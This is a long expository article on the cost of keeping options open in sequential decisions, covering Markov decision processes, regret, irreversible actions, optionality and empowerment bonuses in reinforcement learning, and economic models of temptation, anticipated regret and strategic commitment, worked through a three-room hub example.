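# What keeping options open costs: reward, regret and the timing of commitment in sequential decisions

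## What do options, return and regret mean in a sequential decision?

A sequential decision is a series of choices in which each choice changes what the decision-maker can choose later. A student who takes a law degree gives up a career in surgery, at least for some years. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot later decide to preserve it. The rewards of a commitment begin only once it is made, so people who follow the common advice to keep their options open usually collect less in the meantime. Economists, control engineers, computer scientists and psychologists have all tried to determine how much reward is lost by waiting and when waiting is still worthwhile.

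Much of their work is based on a single model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces to Richard Bellman in 1957 and Martin Puterman in 1994.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in discrete time steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a complete description of its situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, and moves to the next state in a *transition* that may involve chance. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, lists states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as the parts of an MDP, along with a discount rate γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now.

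"Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. In practice this restricts how one writes down the state more than what one can model. If a door has locked behind the agent and this affects what it can do next, the state has to include the fact that the door is locked.

Steps can be of any length, and actions can range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school, both examples from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. When the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, there is always a policy that does best from every state at once, and it need not randomise. This gives "the best the agent could have done" a definite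 value, which any measure of loss requires.

For example, an agent starts in a hub with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can stay in the hub for a reward of 0.2 or walk through a door, which then locks behind it permanently. One room gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other two give 0. There are four states and the transitions are deterministic, so the agent could be unsure only about which room gives the reward. In this example, knowing the goal means knowing which room that is.

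### Return

What the agent tries to maximise is its *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with each later reward weighted by a further factor of γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its undiscounted value. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The same total, G, follows from G = 1 + 0.9G, because a stream of ones is a one followed by the same stream a step later. As Rawat notes, the total rises to 100 at γ = 0.99, which is why many results about losses include a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

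If the agent knows that A is the right room, entering at once returns 10. Staying in the hub forever returns 0.2 × 10 = 2.

These figures count the reward for the agent's first action in full, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* does. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead attaches rewards to states and starts counting with the state the agent already occupies. Under that convention, an agent that moves from the hub to the right room also collects 0.2 for starting in the hub, so its return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The choice of convention doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, but numbers from the two conventions can't be compared directly.

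The discount rate affects how an agent makes commitments. At γ = 0 the agent is what Sutton and Barto call myopic, and it takes whichever action gives the largest reward on the next step. That can be a mistake for an agent that cares about later steps, since maximising immediate reward "can reduce access to future rewards", as Sutton and Barto write. A myopic agent that knows only that the hub gives a reward of 0.2 and a dull room gives 0.3 would lock itself in the dull room, whatever lay behind the other doors.

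### Reachable states and irreversible actions

"Access to future rewards" needs a definition that does not depend on what the rewards are. The usual definition starts from the *reachable set*, the states an agent can still get to from its current state. *Reductive MDPs* (2022) builds such a set for a process with fixed behaviour by combining the starting state, the states one step away, the states two steps away, and so on. Reachability can go in only one direction, so B may be reachable from the hub even if the hub is not reachable from B.

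When an agent has choices, its reachable set must include every state those choices could lead to. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) let a policy permit several actions in the same state, so a policy that permits every action gives the full reachable set. Starting from the hub, this set contains four states (the hub, A, B and C), while starting from inside a room, it contains only that room.

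*Optionality* is a general word for how much an agent can still bring about from a state, by whatever measure one states. The simplest measure counts reachable states and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the answer in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one state from the set. The hub has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, a room log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Turner and colleagues count something else, the different patterns of visits to states that fixed policies can produce, and here the two counts happen to agree. From the hub the agent can stay forever or go into one of three rooms, which makes four patterns, and from a room there is one. (In reinforcement learning "option" is also a technical term for a packaged course of action that runs over several steps. The word has its everyday sense here.)

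An *irreversible action* is one after which the agent can no longer reach some state it could reach before. When chance plays no part, an action is irreversible exactly when the agent cannot get back to the state it left. If it can get back, it can still go everywhere it could have gone before. If it cannot, it has lost at least the state it left, which was in the reachable set because that set includes the starting point. Walking from the hub into any room is therefore irreversible, but staying in the hub is not.

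When an action's outcome depends on chance, the agent may be able to undo one possible outcome but not reliably undo another. Canonaco and colleagues take a distinction from earlier work on planning. An action is *weakly* reversible if each of its possible outcomes has at least one run of events that leads back. It is *strongly* reversible if some policy guarantees the return, assuming that an action repeated forever keeps producing all of its possible outcomes. To this they add the cost of getting back. In their example, a shopping program puts an item in a cart, which it can undo at a cost of 1, and then places the order. If the order has not shipped, getting back to a full cart means cancelling, searching again and adding the item again, at a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the total is 12, including 10 for sending the item back. Both totals assume that the item stays in stock. If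 it goes out of stock while the program is adding it again, the program has to go back to searching, and this could happen any number of times. So even when a policy is certain to recover eventually, there may be no finite limit on what recovery might cost.

Most real commitments, like the shopping order, can be reversed at a loss, as when people leave careers or break leases. In the hub, commitments can't be reversed at all, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes them harsher than usual. At the other extreme are problems with no irreversible actions. Rawat works through one in which an engine is either good or worn. Keeping a good engine earns 1 and wears it out with probability one half, keeping a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing the engine costs 0.5 and always yields a good one. The agent can reach either state from the other, so it can lose a lot of reward through mistakes but can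 never permanently lose access to a state.

Each of the rooms is an *absorbing state*, one that the agent cannot leave. Sutton and Barto use the term for the end of a task, after which all rewards are zero. Turner and colleagues use "terminal state" and allow it to keep giving rewards, as the right room does. Entering a room is also a *commitment*, an irreversible action that serves one goal and gives up others. An irreversible action need not be a commitment. Going through a one-way door between two identical corridors is irreversible, but it gives up no goal unless somebody cares about the first corridor for its own sake.

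### Regret, with and without knowledge of the goal

The level of a return means little by itself. Adding a constant c to every reward in a process that never ends raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) but leaves the differences between returns unchanged. Regret is therefore defined as a difference. The *regret* of a policy is the expected return of the best policy available to an agent with the same information, minus the policy's own expected return. If the agent knows that A is right, entering A has zero regret, staying in the hub forever has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8, and entering B has a regret of 10.

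Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, define regret in the same way for a single run of a known process, but they use costs instead of rewards, so the subtraction is reversed. They also prove that a policy's regret is the sum of the gaps at each step along its path, where a gap is how much the agent loses by taking its chosen action once and acting optimally afterwards. Their proof covers tasks with a final goal and no discounting, but the same argument holds with discounting if each later gap is multiplied by the corresponding power of γ.

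In the engine example, the best policy keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one, and its return from a good engine is about 5.34. Replacing a good engine once, then following the best policy, loses about 1.03. An agent that replaces the engine at every step always has a good one, so it makes the same mistake each time and loses 1.03 × 10, or about 10.3, in total. Direct calculation gives the same result, since a reward of −0.5 per step forever returns −5, which is about 10.3 below 5.34. Regret of this kind can therefore be traced to the particular steps at which an agent made a mistake, including steps at which it only waited.

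All of this assumes that the agent knows its goal. If it doesn't, regret can be measured against either of two benchmarks, and the results can differ greatly. *Informed regret* is the shortfall from an agent that was told the true goal at the start. Rigter and colleagues use a benchmark of this type for a planner that has several candidate models of the world and cannot tell which is true. Under each candidate, they compare the planner's policy with the policy that would be best if that candidate were true. One of their motivating cases is medical treatment, where a plan based on the average patient may suit a particular patient badly. Informed regret measures how far that plan falls short of what a doctor could have done knowing how the patient would respond, even if no doctor could have known.

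When the agent knows the goal, the two benchmarks are the same policy, so regret is the same against either. They differ when the agent doesn't know the goal. Suppose each of three rooms is equally likely to be the right one, and the agent is never told which. Entering any one of them returns 10 with probability one third, or 3.33 on average, which is better than the 2 from staying put. An informed agent would get 10.

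| Policy | Regret, if the agent knows A is right | Regret, if each room is equally likely | Informed regret, averaged over the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A at once | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Enter B at once | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Stay in the hub forever | 8 | 1.33 | 8 |

The last two columns differ by 6.67 in every row. That amount is what ignorance costs, and no choice of policy can reduce it so long as the agent learns nothing. With fixed probabilities, then, regret and average informed regret always rank policies in the same order, and the choice between them is a choice about whether to charge the agent for what it could not have known. (Work on learning algorithms often reports a *total* regret, added up over many rounds of training. The figures above concern a single run.)

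*Anticipated regret* is the unpleasant feeling a person expects to have about options not taken, which is different from regret in the technical sense. Someone who enters A on one-in-three odds and then finds that B was right may feel wretched, even though the choice was the best available and its technical regret is zero. Staying in the hub forever has an expected loss of 1.33, but a person who does so may never feel any regret. People also act on the feeling in advance, and may accept a lower expected return to avoid it. Whether they keep options open for this reason is a psychological question that can't be answered by calculating returns.

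### Loss or purchase

An agent that knows A is right and lingers in the hub gives up reward for nothing, because it has no use for its two bits of optionality. Suppose instead that the agent does not know which room is right, but somebody will tell it later. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies agents that must act before they learn their true objective, and concludes that they should preserve their ability to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. In the hub, that means leaving all three doors open. The agent behaves as before and the 0.2 per step is unchanged, but waiting may now let it choose the right door once it learns which one that is.

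## If extra options never hurt, why does keeping them cost reward?

A free extra option can't make an agent worse off if the agent acts alone and picks whatever has the highest expected return. Economists usually put this in terms of *menus*, sets of alternatives from which somebody will later pick one. If u(x) is the expected return from alternative x, the value of a menu M to such an agent is the maximum of u(x) over M. If a menu N contains everything in M and more, the best element of M is also in N, so N is at least as valuable as M.

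The proof also works for sequential decisions, with policies in place of alternatives. If we add a fourth door to the hub and change nothing else, the agent can still follow all its old policies for the same return by ignoring the new door, so its best return can't fall. The same is true when the goal is uncertain, because the inequality holds for each possible goal and therefore for any average over them.

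"Never worse" still allows "no better". Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, characterise the standard decision-maker as someone who judges a menu only by its best element, and who therefore gains nothing when a second menu, no better than the first, is added to it. An agent that knows A is the right room gets 10 from a hub with three doors, and would still get 10 if somebody bricked up B and C. (Extra alternatives can be worth something to a person who is unsure what they will want later, a case that David Kreps analysed in 1979.)

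The proof that extra options never hurt compares menus that are available at the same moment and require giving up the same amount of reward. It doesn't show that an agent should act to keep its options open. Having the hub's four actions doesn't reduce the agent's reward, since it can take A and ignore the rest. But to have the same four actions at the next step, it has to stay, which uses up this step. If the agent knows A is right, entering at once is worth 10, while staying gives 0.2 plus a menu worth 10 one step later, or 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The menu would have to be worth about 10.9 at the next step to justify staying, and no door in the hub leads to that much.

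### Delay, detours and irreversible rewards

The simplest cost of keeping options is delay. An agent that waits t steps in the hub and then enters A collects 0.2 per step while it waits, which adds up to 2(1 − 0.9^t), and then a stream worth 10, discounted by 0.9^t. Its return is 2 + 8 × 0.9^t, so its regret is

8(1 − 0.9^t).

Waiting one step loses 0.8 in discounted reward, waiting five loses 3.28, and waiting forever loses 8. In general, if the right room gives R per step and the hub gives h, waiting t steps loses (R − h)(1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ).

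A more patient agent loses more reward by waiting, but a smaller share of its total. With γ = 0.99, it loses 3.92 over a five-step wait instead of 3.28, because it puts more weight on the later steps of the wait, and it loses 80 if it waits forever. Since it has 100 to gain instead of 10, the five-step wait forgoes about 4% of the total, compared with a third for the less patient agent.

An agent can keep some options open by taking a longer route to the reward. Suppose the hub contains a key that stops doors from locking, and fetching it takes two steps with no reward. An agent that fetches the key and then enters A gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, a loss of 1.9. That is more than it would lose by waiting two steps (1.52) and less than by waiting three (2.17). The loss stops growing after the detour, because the agent then collects the full reward in A and can leave whenever it likes. If it already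 knows that A is right and will stay right, it still loses 1.9 to keep options it will never use.

Without the key, there is no such route. The only way to get 1 per step is to go through a door that locks, so an agent that refuses every irreversible action can never get a return above 2, however much time it has. It gives up 80% of the attainable return at any discount rate. Many real rewards also require an irreversible action, such as eating a meal. In Rawat's engine problem, keeping both states reachable doesn't reduce reward.

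### A bound on what an optionality bonus can cost

Designers of artificial agents sometimes build in a preference for open options by adding an *optionality bonus*, an extra reward of β times the optionality of a state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) do this with empowerment in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to what it later observes. In one of their two versions, they compute the empowerment of every state before adding it to the ordinary reward. The result is an ordinary MDP with a different reward, which the usual methods can solve. The resulting policy is optimal for the altered reward, but may not be optimal for the original.

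A short argument limits the damage. Write V(π) for the ordinary return of a policy π, and B(π) for the optionality it collects, added up over time with the same discounting. If the measure always lies between 0 and H, then B(π) lies between 0 and H/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy that maximises V, and π_β the policy that maximises V + βB. Since π_β is at least as good as π* by the altered standard,

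V(π_β) + βB(π_β) ≥ V(π*) + βB(π*).

Moving terms across gives

V(π*) − V(π_β) ≤ β[B(π_β) − B(π*)] ≤ βH/(1 − γ).

The left-hand side is the agent's regret, so regret is at most βH/(1 − γ). The argument uses only the measure's range. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives the same comparison for penalties instead of bonuses and remarks that it holds for penalties in general. In that version, the loss is at most the weight times the penalty that the best unpenalised policy would incur. The middle expression above is the counterpart for bonuses, and it can be much smaller than βH/(1 − γ). If the reward-maximising policy already keeps as many options open as any policy could, the bonus causes no regret at any weight.

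Optionality, measured by counting reachable states, is 2 bits in the hub and 0 in a room, so H = 2. If the agent receives the bonus for the state each action leads to, staying forever collects 2 bits per step, or 20 in total after discounting. With the bonus included, staying forever is worth 2 + 20β and entering A at once is worth 10, so the two are equal at β = 0.4. Waiting t steps before entering is worth a weighted average of these two values, so it is never strictly the best choice. The agent therefore enters at once with a regret of 0 when β is below 0.4, and stays forever with a regret of 8 when β is above 0.4.

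At the threshold the bound is 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 8, which is the actual loss, so no smaller multiple of βH/(1 − γ) could hold for every problem. Away from the threshold the bound is loose. At β = 0.3 it allows a regret of 6 when the true figure is 0, and at β = 1 it allows 20 when the agent can't lose more than 8 by staying. (Leibfried and his co-authors attach the bonus to the state the agent is already in. Every policy then collects the hub's 2 bits at the first step, which moves the threshold to 8/18, or about 0.44. There the simple bound gives 8.9, while the middle expression still gives 8.)

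A designer who knew only H and γ, and wanted to be sure of losing no more than 1, would have to set β at 0.05. That is an eighth of what would be safe in the hub. The jump at 0.4 is still a good reason for caution, because someone who raised β gradually while watching the agent would see no effect at 0.39 and a loss of four fifths of the return at 0.41.

### The frontier between reward and options

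The jump is easier to understand from a list of what the agent can get for each amount of optionality it keeps. A *discounted bit* is one bit of optionality for one step, with later steps discounted in the same way as later rewards.

| Steps waited before entering A | Discounted bits kept | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8.19 | 6.72 | 3.28 |
| Forever | 20 | 2 | 8 |

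Each extra step of waiting reduces reward by 0.8 and keeps 2 bits, both discounted by the same factor, so the points lie on a straight line, with 0.4 of return lost for every discounted bit kept. The weight β is the most return the agent will give up per bit, so it keeps no bits if β is below 0.4 and all 20 if β is above 0.4.

A designer who wants something in between can impose a constraint instead of a bonus. Requiring at least b discounted bits, for any b up to 20, reduces reward by 0.4b. Requiring that all four states remain reachable for the first five steps reduces it by 3.28, and requiring this at every step reduces it by 8. A constraint sets how much optionality the agent must keep, and the reward lost depends on the problem. A bonus sets the most reward the agent will give up per bit, but the designer can't always predict how much optionality it will keep.

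In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, the combinations of return and discounted optionality that an agent can achieve form a convex polygon, if the agent can also pick a policy at random at the start. The upper edge of the polygon is the frontier, which consists of straight segments. The return given up per extra bit of optionality is constant along each segment and rises from one segment to the next, because an agent that trades well first gains the bits that require giving up the least return. Gradually increasing β therefore leaves the agent's return unchanged for a while and then makes it drop suddenly.

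Adding the key changes the hub's frontier a great deal. Fetching it and entering A keeps all four places reachable at every step, which gives 20 discounted bits and a return of 8.1. The new line runs from a return of 10 with no bits to a return of 8.1 with 20, so the agent gives up 0.095 of return per bit. A bonus above 0.095 per bit makes the agent fetch the key, which raises its regret to 1.9, and a larger bonus doesn't raise it further. The same bonus can therefore reduce the return by 8 in one building and by 1.9 in another that differs only by a key, so a designer can infer little about the right β for one problem from a value that worked well in another.

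### Entropy as a bonus

The most studied bonus is probably *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is. Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action in a state, and it is highest, at the logarithm of the number of actions, when the agent picks each action with equal probability. With weight τ and |𝒜| actions, H is log |𝒜| and the bound becomes τ log |𝒜|/(1 − γ). *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound by comparing the two optimal policies as above, and a survey, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the same guarantee. The proof works whether the bonus depends only on the state or, like entropy, on the policy's choices in that state.

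Most people who use this bonus do so because it makes good policies easier to find, not because they want an agent to act randomly for its own sake. For one common training method, the natural policy gradient, Cen and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to solve the problem with the entropy bonus grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. An earlier bound for the method without the bonus grows with 1/ε. The faster result is for the problem with the bonus, so they set τ to (1 − γ)ε/(4 log |𝒜|), which is small enough to bring the final policy within ε of the best return in the original problem, a small known loss that the designer accepts in return for less computation.

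That loss is usually far smaller than the bound. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss falls roughly like e^(−Δ/τ) as τ shrinks, where Δ is the smallest gap in return between a best action and one that is not best. In the hub, Δ is 0.8, the return lost by waiting one step. Suppose the agent knows A is right and has only one action once it is inside a room. With natural logarithms and τ = 1, the best policy for the altered reward stays in the hub with a probability of about 0.43 at each step, and its regret is about 0.55, compared with a bound of 13.9. At τ = 0.2, it stays with a probability of about 0.02, and its regret is about 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the earlier figure, while the bound falls to 2.8, a fifth of its earlier value.

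There is no jump here because the frontier is curved. An agent that always enters A can gain a noticeable amount of entropy by staying once in a hundred steps, while losing almost no reward, but each further bit requires giving up more reward than the last. With a bonus for reachable states, every bit requires giving up the same amount of reward until the agent has gained them all. However, entropy depends on the number of actions, not on where they lead, so a locked room with four buttons that do nothing offers as much entropy as the hub with its four choices.

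### Counting the same options twice

A bonus for keeping options open can reduce return because an optimal policy already takes the usefulness of options into account. It chooses the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus γ times the best return available from the next state, and that best return includes whatever the agent expects to gain from the options it will have there. A bonus counts this value a second time and also adds value for options the agent has no prospect of using.

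Suppose the three rooms are equally likely to be right and somebody will tell the agent which one is after one step. Entering a room before then returns 3.33 on average, while staying for a step and then entering the right room returns 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. An agent that maximises return therefore stays for the first step without a bonus. With a bonus with β = 0.5, it still stays for that step, but when it learns that A is right, it compares 10 for entering with 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12 for staying, and stays forever. The bonus lowers its return from 9.2 to 2 without improving its first decision, which was already correct.

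One way to avoid this is to reward changes in optionality rather than its level. If Ω(s) is the optionality of state s, let the agent receive γΩ(s′) − Ω(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. Over an infinite run, all the terms cancel except −Ω of the starting state, so the total is the same whatever the agent does. In the hub, the total is −2 whether the agent stays forever or enters at once. The bonus therefore doesn't change which policy is best, although it may still affect how quickly a learning algorithm finds it.

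The double-counting argument applies to an agent that already knows how to act optimally, which an agent in training does not. Leibfried and his co-authors expected empowerment to help mainly at the beginning of training, when the policy is still poor. In tests on simulated robots, they report better early performance than existing methods, but final performance that is only competitive with them. This fits the idea that the bonus helps an agent that can't yet work out what its options are worth, and adds little later. The argument also fails if the reward leaves out a goal the designer cares about, because the return from a policy then can't include the value of options for that goal.

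### When an extra option does hurt

The proof that a larger menu is never worse assumes that the chooser picks the best alternative, cares only about the one it gets, and can look through the menu without spending time or other resources. It also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what is on the menu. Economists have built models in which each of these assumptions fails.

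Gul and Pesendorfer consider somebody who decides in the morning where to have lunch. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. They let u stand for how she ranks meals when she can commit to one, and v for how tempting each meal is. The value of a menu M is then

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y).

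She picks the meal with the highest u + v, and her self-control cost is the v of the most tempting meal minus the v of the one she picks. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. A vegetarian restaurant is then worth 5 to her and a hamburger bar 2. At a place that serves both, she still chooses the vegetarian dish, since 5 is more than 2 + 2, but having to resist the hamburger reduces the place's worth to 3. If the hamburger's v were 4, she would give in, and the place that serves both would be worth 2, the same as the hamburger bar. In either case, she would do better to rule out the hamburger in the morning.

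The model assumes *set betweenness*, which means that a menu combining two others is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this excludes some believable cases, which they leave out deliberately to stay close to the standard model. For example, temptation might build up, so that a menu with two desserts is worse than either menu with only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that the assumption excludes plausible forms of temptation. The two groups disagree about how temptation works, but both accept that an option can do harm even if nobody chooses it.

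Anticipated regret can make a larger menu worse even for someone who feels no temptation. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) describes a diner who has to order before she knows what she will enjoy. There is an even chance that beef will give her 4 and chicken 1, or that beef will give her 2 and chicken 4, so on average beef gives 3 and chicken 2.5. If she later finds that another dish on the menu would have been better, she suffers regret equal to K times the difference. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to her. At one that serves both, she still orders beef, but half the time she finds out that chicken would have been better by 2, so the restaurant is worth 3 − K. If K is above 0.5, she prefers a restaurant that serves only chicken to one that serves both, even though she expects to like chicken less.

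The same calculation works in the hub. Suppose a person has to go through a door immediately, doesn't know which room is right, and will find out afterwards. The prospect is worth 3.33 with one door, 3.33 − 3.33K with two, and 3.33 − 6.67K with three. The average informed regret from entering any room is 6.67, so with all three doors available, regret lowers the prospect's value by K times the informed regret. An ordinary maximiser would value all three menus at 3.33. Sarver's chooser would pick the same option as the maximiser from any given menu, because the option with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret, so her dislike of regret affects only which menu she prefers.

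Extra options may still help such a person up to a point. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, add regret to three models of search and find that more options lower utility only beyond some threshold. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, assume that people expect to regret a bad active choice but not a decision to stick with the default. If the default is to stay in the hub forever, for a return of 2, a person with K = 0.3 will go through a door if there are one or two. Adding a third door makes going through one worth 3.33 − 2 = 1.33, so the person stays in the hub.

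*Choosing to Have Less Choice* (Salgado, 2006) argues that people may prefer fewer options because considering each one takes effort, and because they may infer something from a short menu about which alternatives are good. Salgado's laboratory experiment supported both explanations, and the effects persisted as participants gained experience. The first explanation is compatible with the original proof, which assumes that extra options take no effort to consider.

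Rivals can make an option harmful even to a perfectly rational agent with no feelings about it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, and holds out. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now lose more than $1,000 by buying at any price above $16,000, so he would walk away. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept that price, which leaves the buyer $4,000 better off than if he hadn't bought the house.

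We can use a game from *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) to show where the original proof fails. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset or defer. A player who claims while the other defers gets 99, two players who both claim get −1 each, and a player who defers gets 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player claims with probability 0.99 and has an expected payoff of 0. Suppose the first player can visibly give up the ability to defer. The second player then does better to defer, getting 0 instead of −1, and the first player gets 99. If the second player's behaviour were fixed, losing an option could not help the first player, but here it helps because the second player responds to it.

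According to Schelling, the other side has to see the commitment, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The commitment also has to be hard to undo. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the buyer is better off choosing somebody hard to reach or betting with many people at once. The seller may also try to commit first. If two bargainers negotiate by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. In Myerson's game, two players who both give up the ability to defer get −1 each.

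## How are open options measured, and what does each measure get wrong?

A designer who wants to reward an agent for its options, or require it to keep some, needs a number for how much choice each state leaves. The calculations so far used the number of reachable states. Other measures are based on information theory, the variety of possible futures, or the returns an agent could get under a range of goals. The measures mostly agree in the hub because the building is so simple, but small changes to the building make them disagree.

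### Counting reachable states

If R(s) is the reachable set of s, the count is

Ω(s) = log₂ |R(s)|.

An agent that maximizes only Ω never goes through a door that locks, and stays in the hub forever. If it knows that A is right, its regret is 8.

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper for a research event called The Agency Challenge, raises two objections to counting options. First, worthless options count as much as good ones. A million new ways to make yourself suffer would add a million options, and you would have no use for any of them. Second, the count depends on how finely a designer divides the world into states, and anybody could inflate it by offering astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert.

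Suppose builders add 12 empty rooms to the hub. The agent can now reach 16 states, so the hub's optionality rises from 2 bits to 4. With a bonus of β, staying forever is now worth 2 + 40β instead of 2 + 20β, so the bonus needed to keep the agent in the hub falls from 0.4 to 0.2. At β = 0.3, an agent that used to go straight to A for a return of 10 now stays in the hub for a return of 2, even though the new rooms contain nothing of value.

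The paper's other objection is that an agent may be unable to aim at a state that it could reach in principle. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion configurations, or 65 bits. A person who can't solve it can still reach any of them by some sequence of turns, but doesn't know which sequence to use. The same is true of chaotic systems. A small push to one of three stars orbiting each other can lead to many different arrangements in the distant future, but whoever gives the push can't predict which. If a fault made every door in the hub lead to A, B or C at random, all four states would still be reachable and the count would still be 2 bits, but the agent could no longer choose a room.

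### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, begin with *mobility*, the number of distinct actions an agent can take. Mobility is a good guide to the strength of a position in board games such as Othello. They suggest that money, social status and (for a bacterium) sugar are useful for much the same reason, since each gives its owner more choices. But mobility counts actions even if they have no effect, so the locked room whose four buttons do nothing has the same mobility as the hub. They therefore measure how much an agent's actions can change what it later perceives.

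The result is empowerment, which *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, writes for n steps as

E = max over p(a) of I(a ; o),

where a is a sequence of n actions, p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and o is what the agent observes at the end. I is *mutual information*, the uncertainty about the observation before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the two parts as the variety of outcomes and the agent's control over them.

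In the ordinary hub, an agent that picks its four actions with equal probability creates 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will be. Knowing the action removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. With the faulty doors, the agent does best to stay half the time and try a door half the time. That creates 1.79 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.79 bits remain once its action is known, so empowerment is 1 bit. This is right for an agent that can only choose between staying and leaving. In the room with the dead buttons, empowerment is 0. Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If the doors work but the three rooms look the same from inside, it is again 1 bit.

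Empowerment therefore accounts for randomness, but not for whether the options are worth anything or whether the agent knows how to use them. Adding 12 empty rooms raises it to 4 bits, just as it raises the count. Every sequence of turns has a definite, visible effect on a Rubik's cube, so over a long enough horizon the cube offers 65 bits of empowerment to an expert and a beginner alike. Klyubin and his co-authors intended empowerment to ignore what the agent knows. They compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, so they measure what the body could do under any controller.

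Their formula understates what an agent can do because it has the agent choose the whole sequence of actions at the start, without using what it observes on the way. Suppose the hub leads to a lobby with three doors whose order changes every day, and signs in the lobby show which is which. An agent that chooses its moves in advance has no control over which room it ends up in, while one that reads the signs can reach any of them, which gives it log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which the agent can react to what it observes, so that empowerment matches what an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can do.

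The horizon n also matters, because n-step empowerment counts only states the agent can reach in n steps. Suppose the empty room B contains a dial with 16 settings, any of which the agent can select in one step. One-step empowerment is then 4 bits in B and still 2 in the hub. If the agent knows A is right and gets a bonus of β per bit, entering A is worth 10, staying is worth 2 + 20β and entering B is worth 40β. Once β exceeds 0.25, the agent locks itself in B and gets no reward, a regret of 10. Over two steps, an agent in the hub can end up in any of 19 states (the hub, A, C, or B with the dial at any setting), which is 4.25 bits, so the hub now has higher empowerment than B. With two-step empowerment and β above about 0.19, the agent stays in the hub forever, a regret of 8.

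Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same failure in an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the effect is immediate and predictable. He compares it to people getting hooked on computer games, and doubts that any change to the agent would solve the problem. He proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy and an agent that runs low loses control of its movements. Its empowerment then falls unless it leaves the switch to recharge.

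Agents that seek empowerment can also behave sensibly without any reward. Leibfried and his co-authors note that such agents can learn to balance a pole. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a 2015 result by Mohamed and Rezende, in which agents threatened by predators or flowing lava barricaded themselves in or kept away, even if that meant staying in a tiny corner of the room. An agent that maximises empowerment may therefore give up many options now to protect a few later, because it would have none if it died.

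### Adding empowerment to reward

Besides computing empowerment in advance and adding it to the reward, Leibfried and colleagues have a method in which the agent learns to pursue both together. At each step it receives

αR(s, a) + β log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)],

where R is the ordinary reward, α is its weight, π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent takes action a in state s, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that an observer who saw the next state s′ would assign to that action. The logarithm is large when the agent does something hard to predict whose effect reveals what it did. Its average is the mutual information between action and outcome under the agent's actual policy.

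The best attainable value then satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over π and q of the average of { αR(s, a) + β log [q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)] + γV(s′) }.

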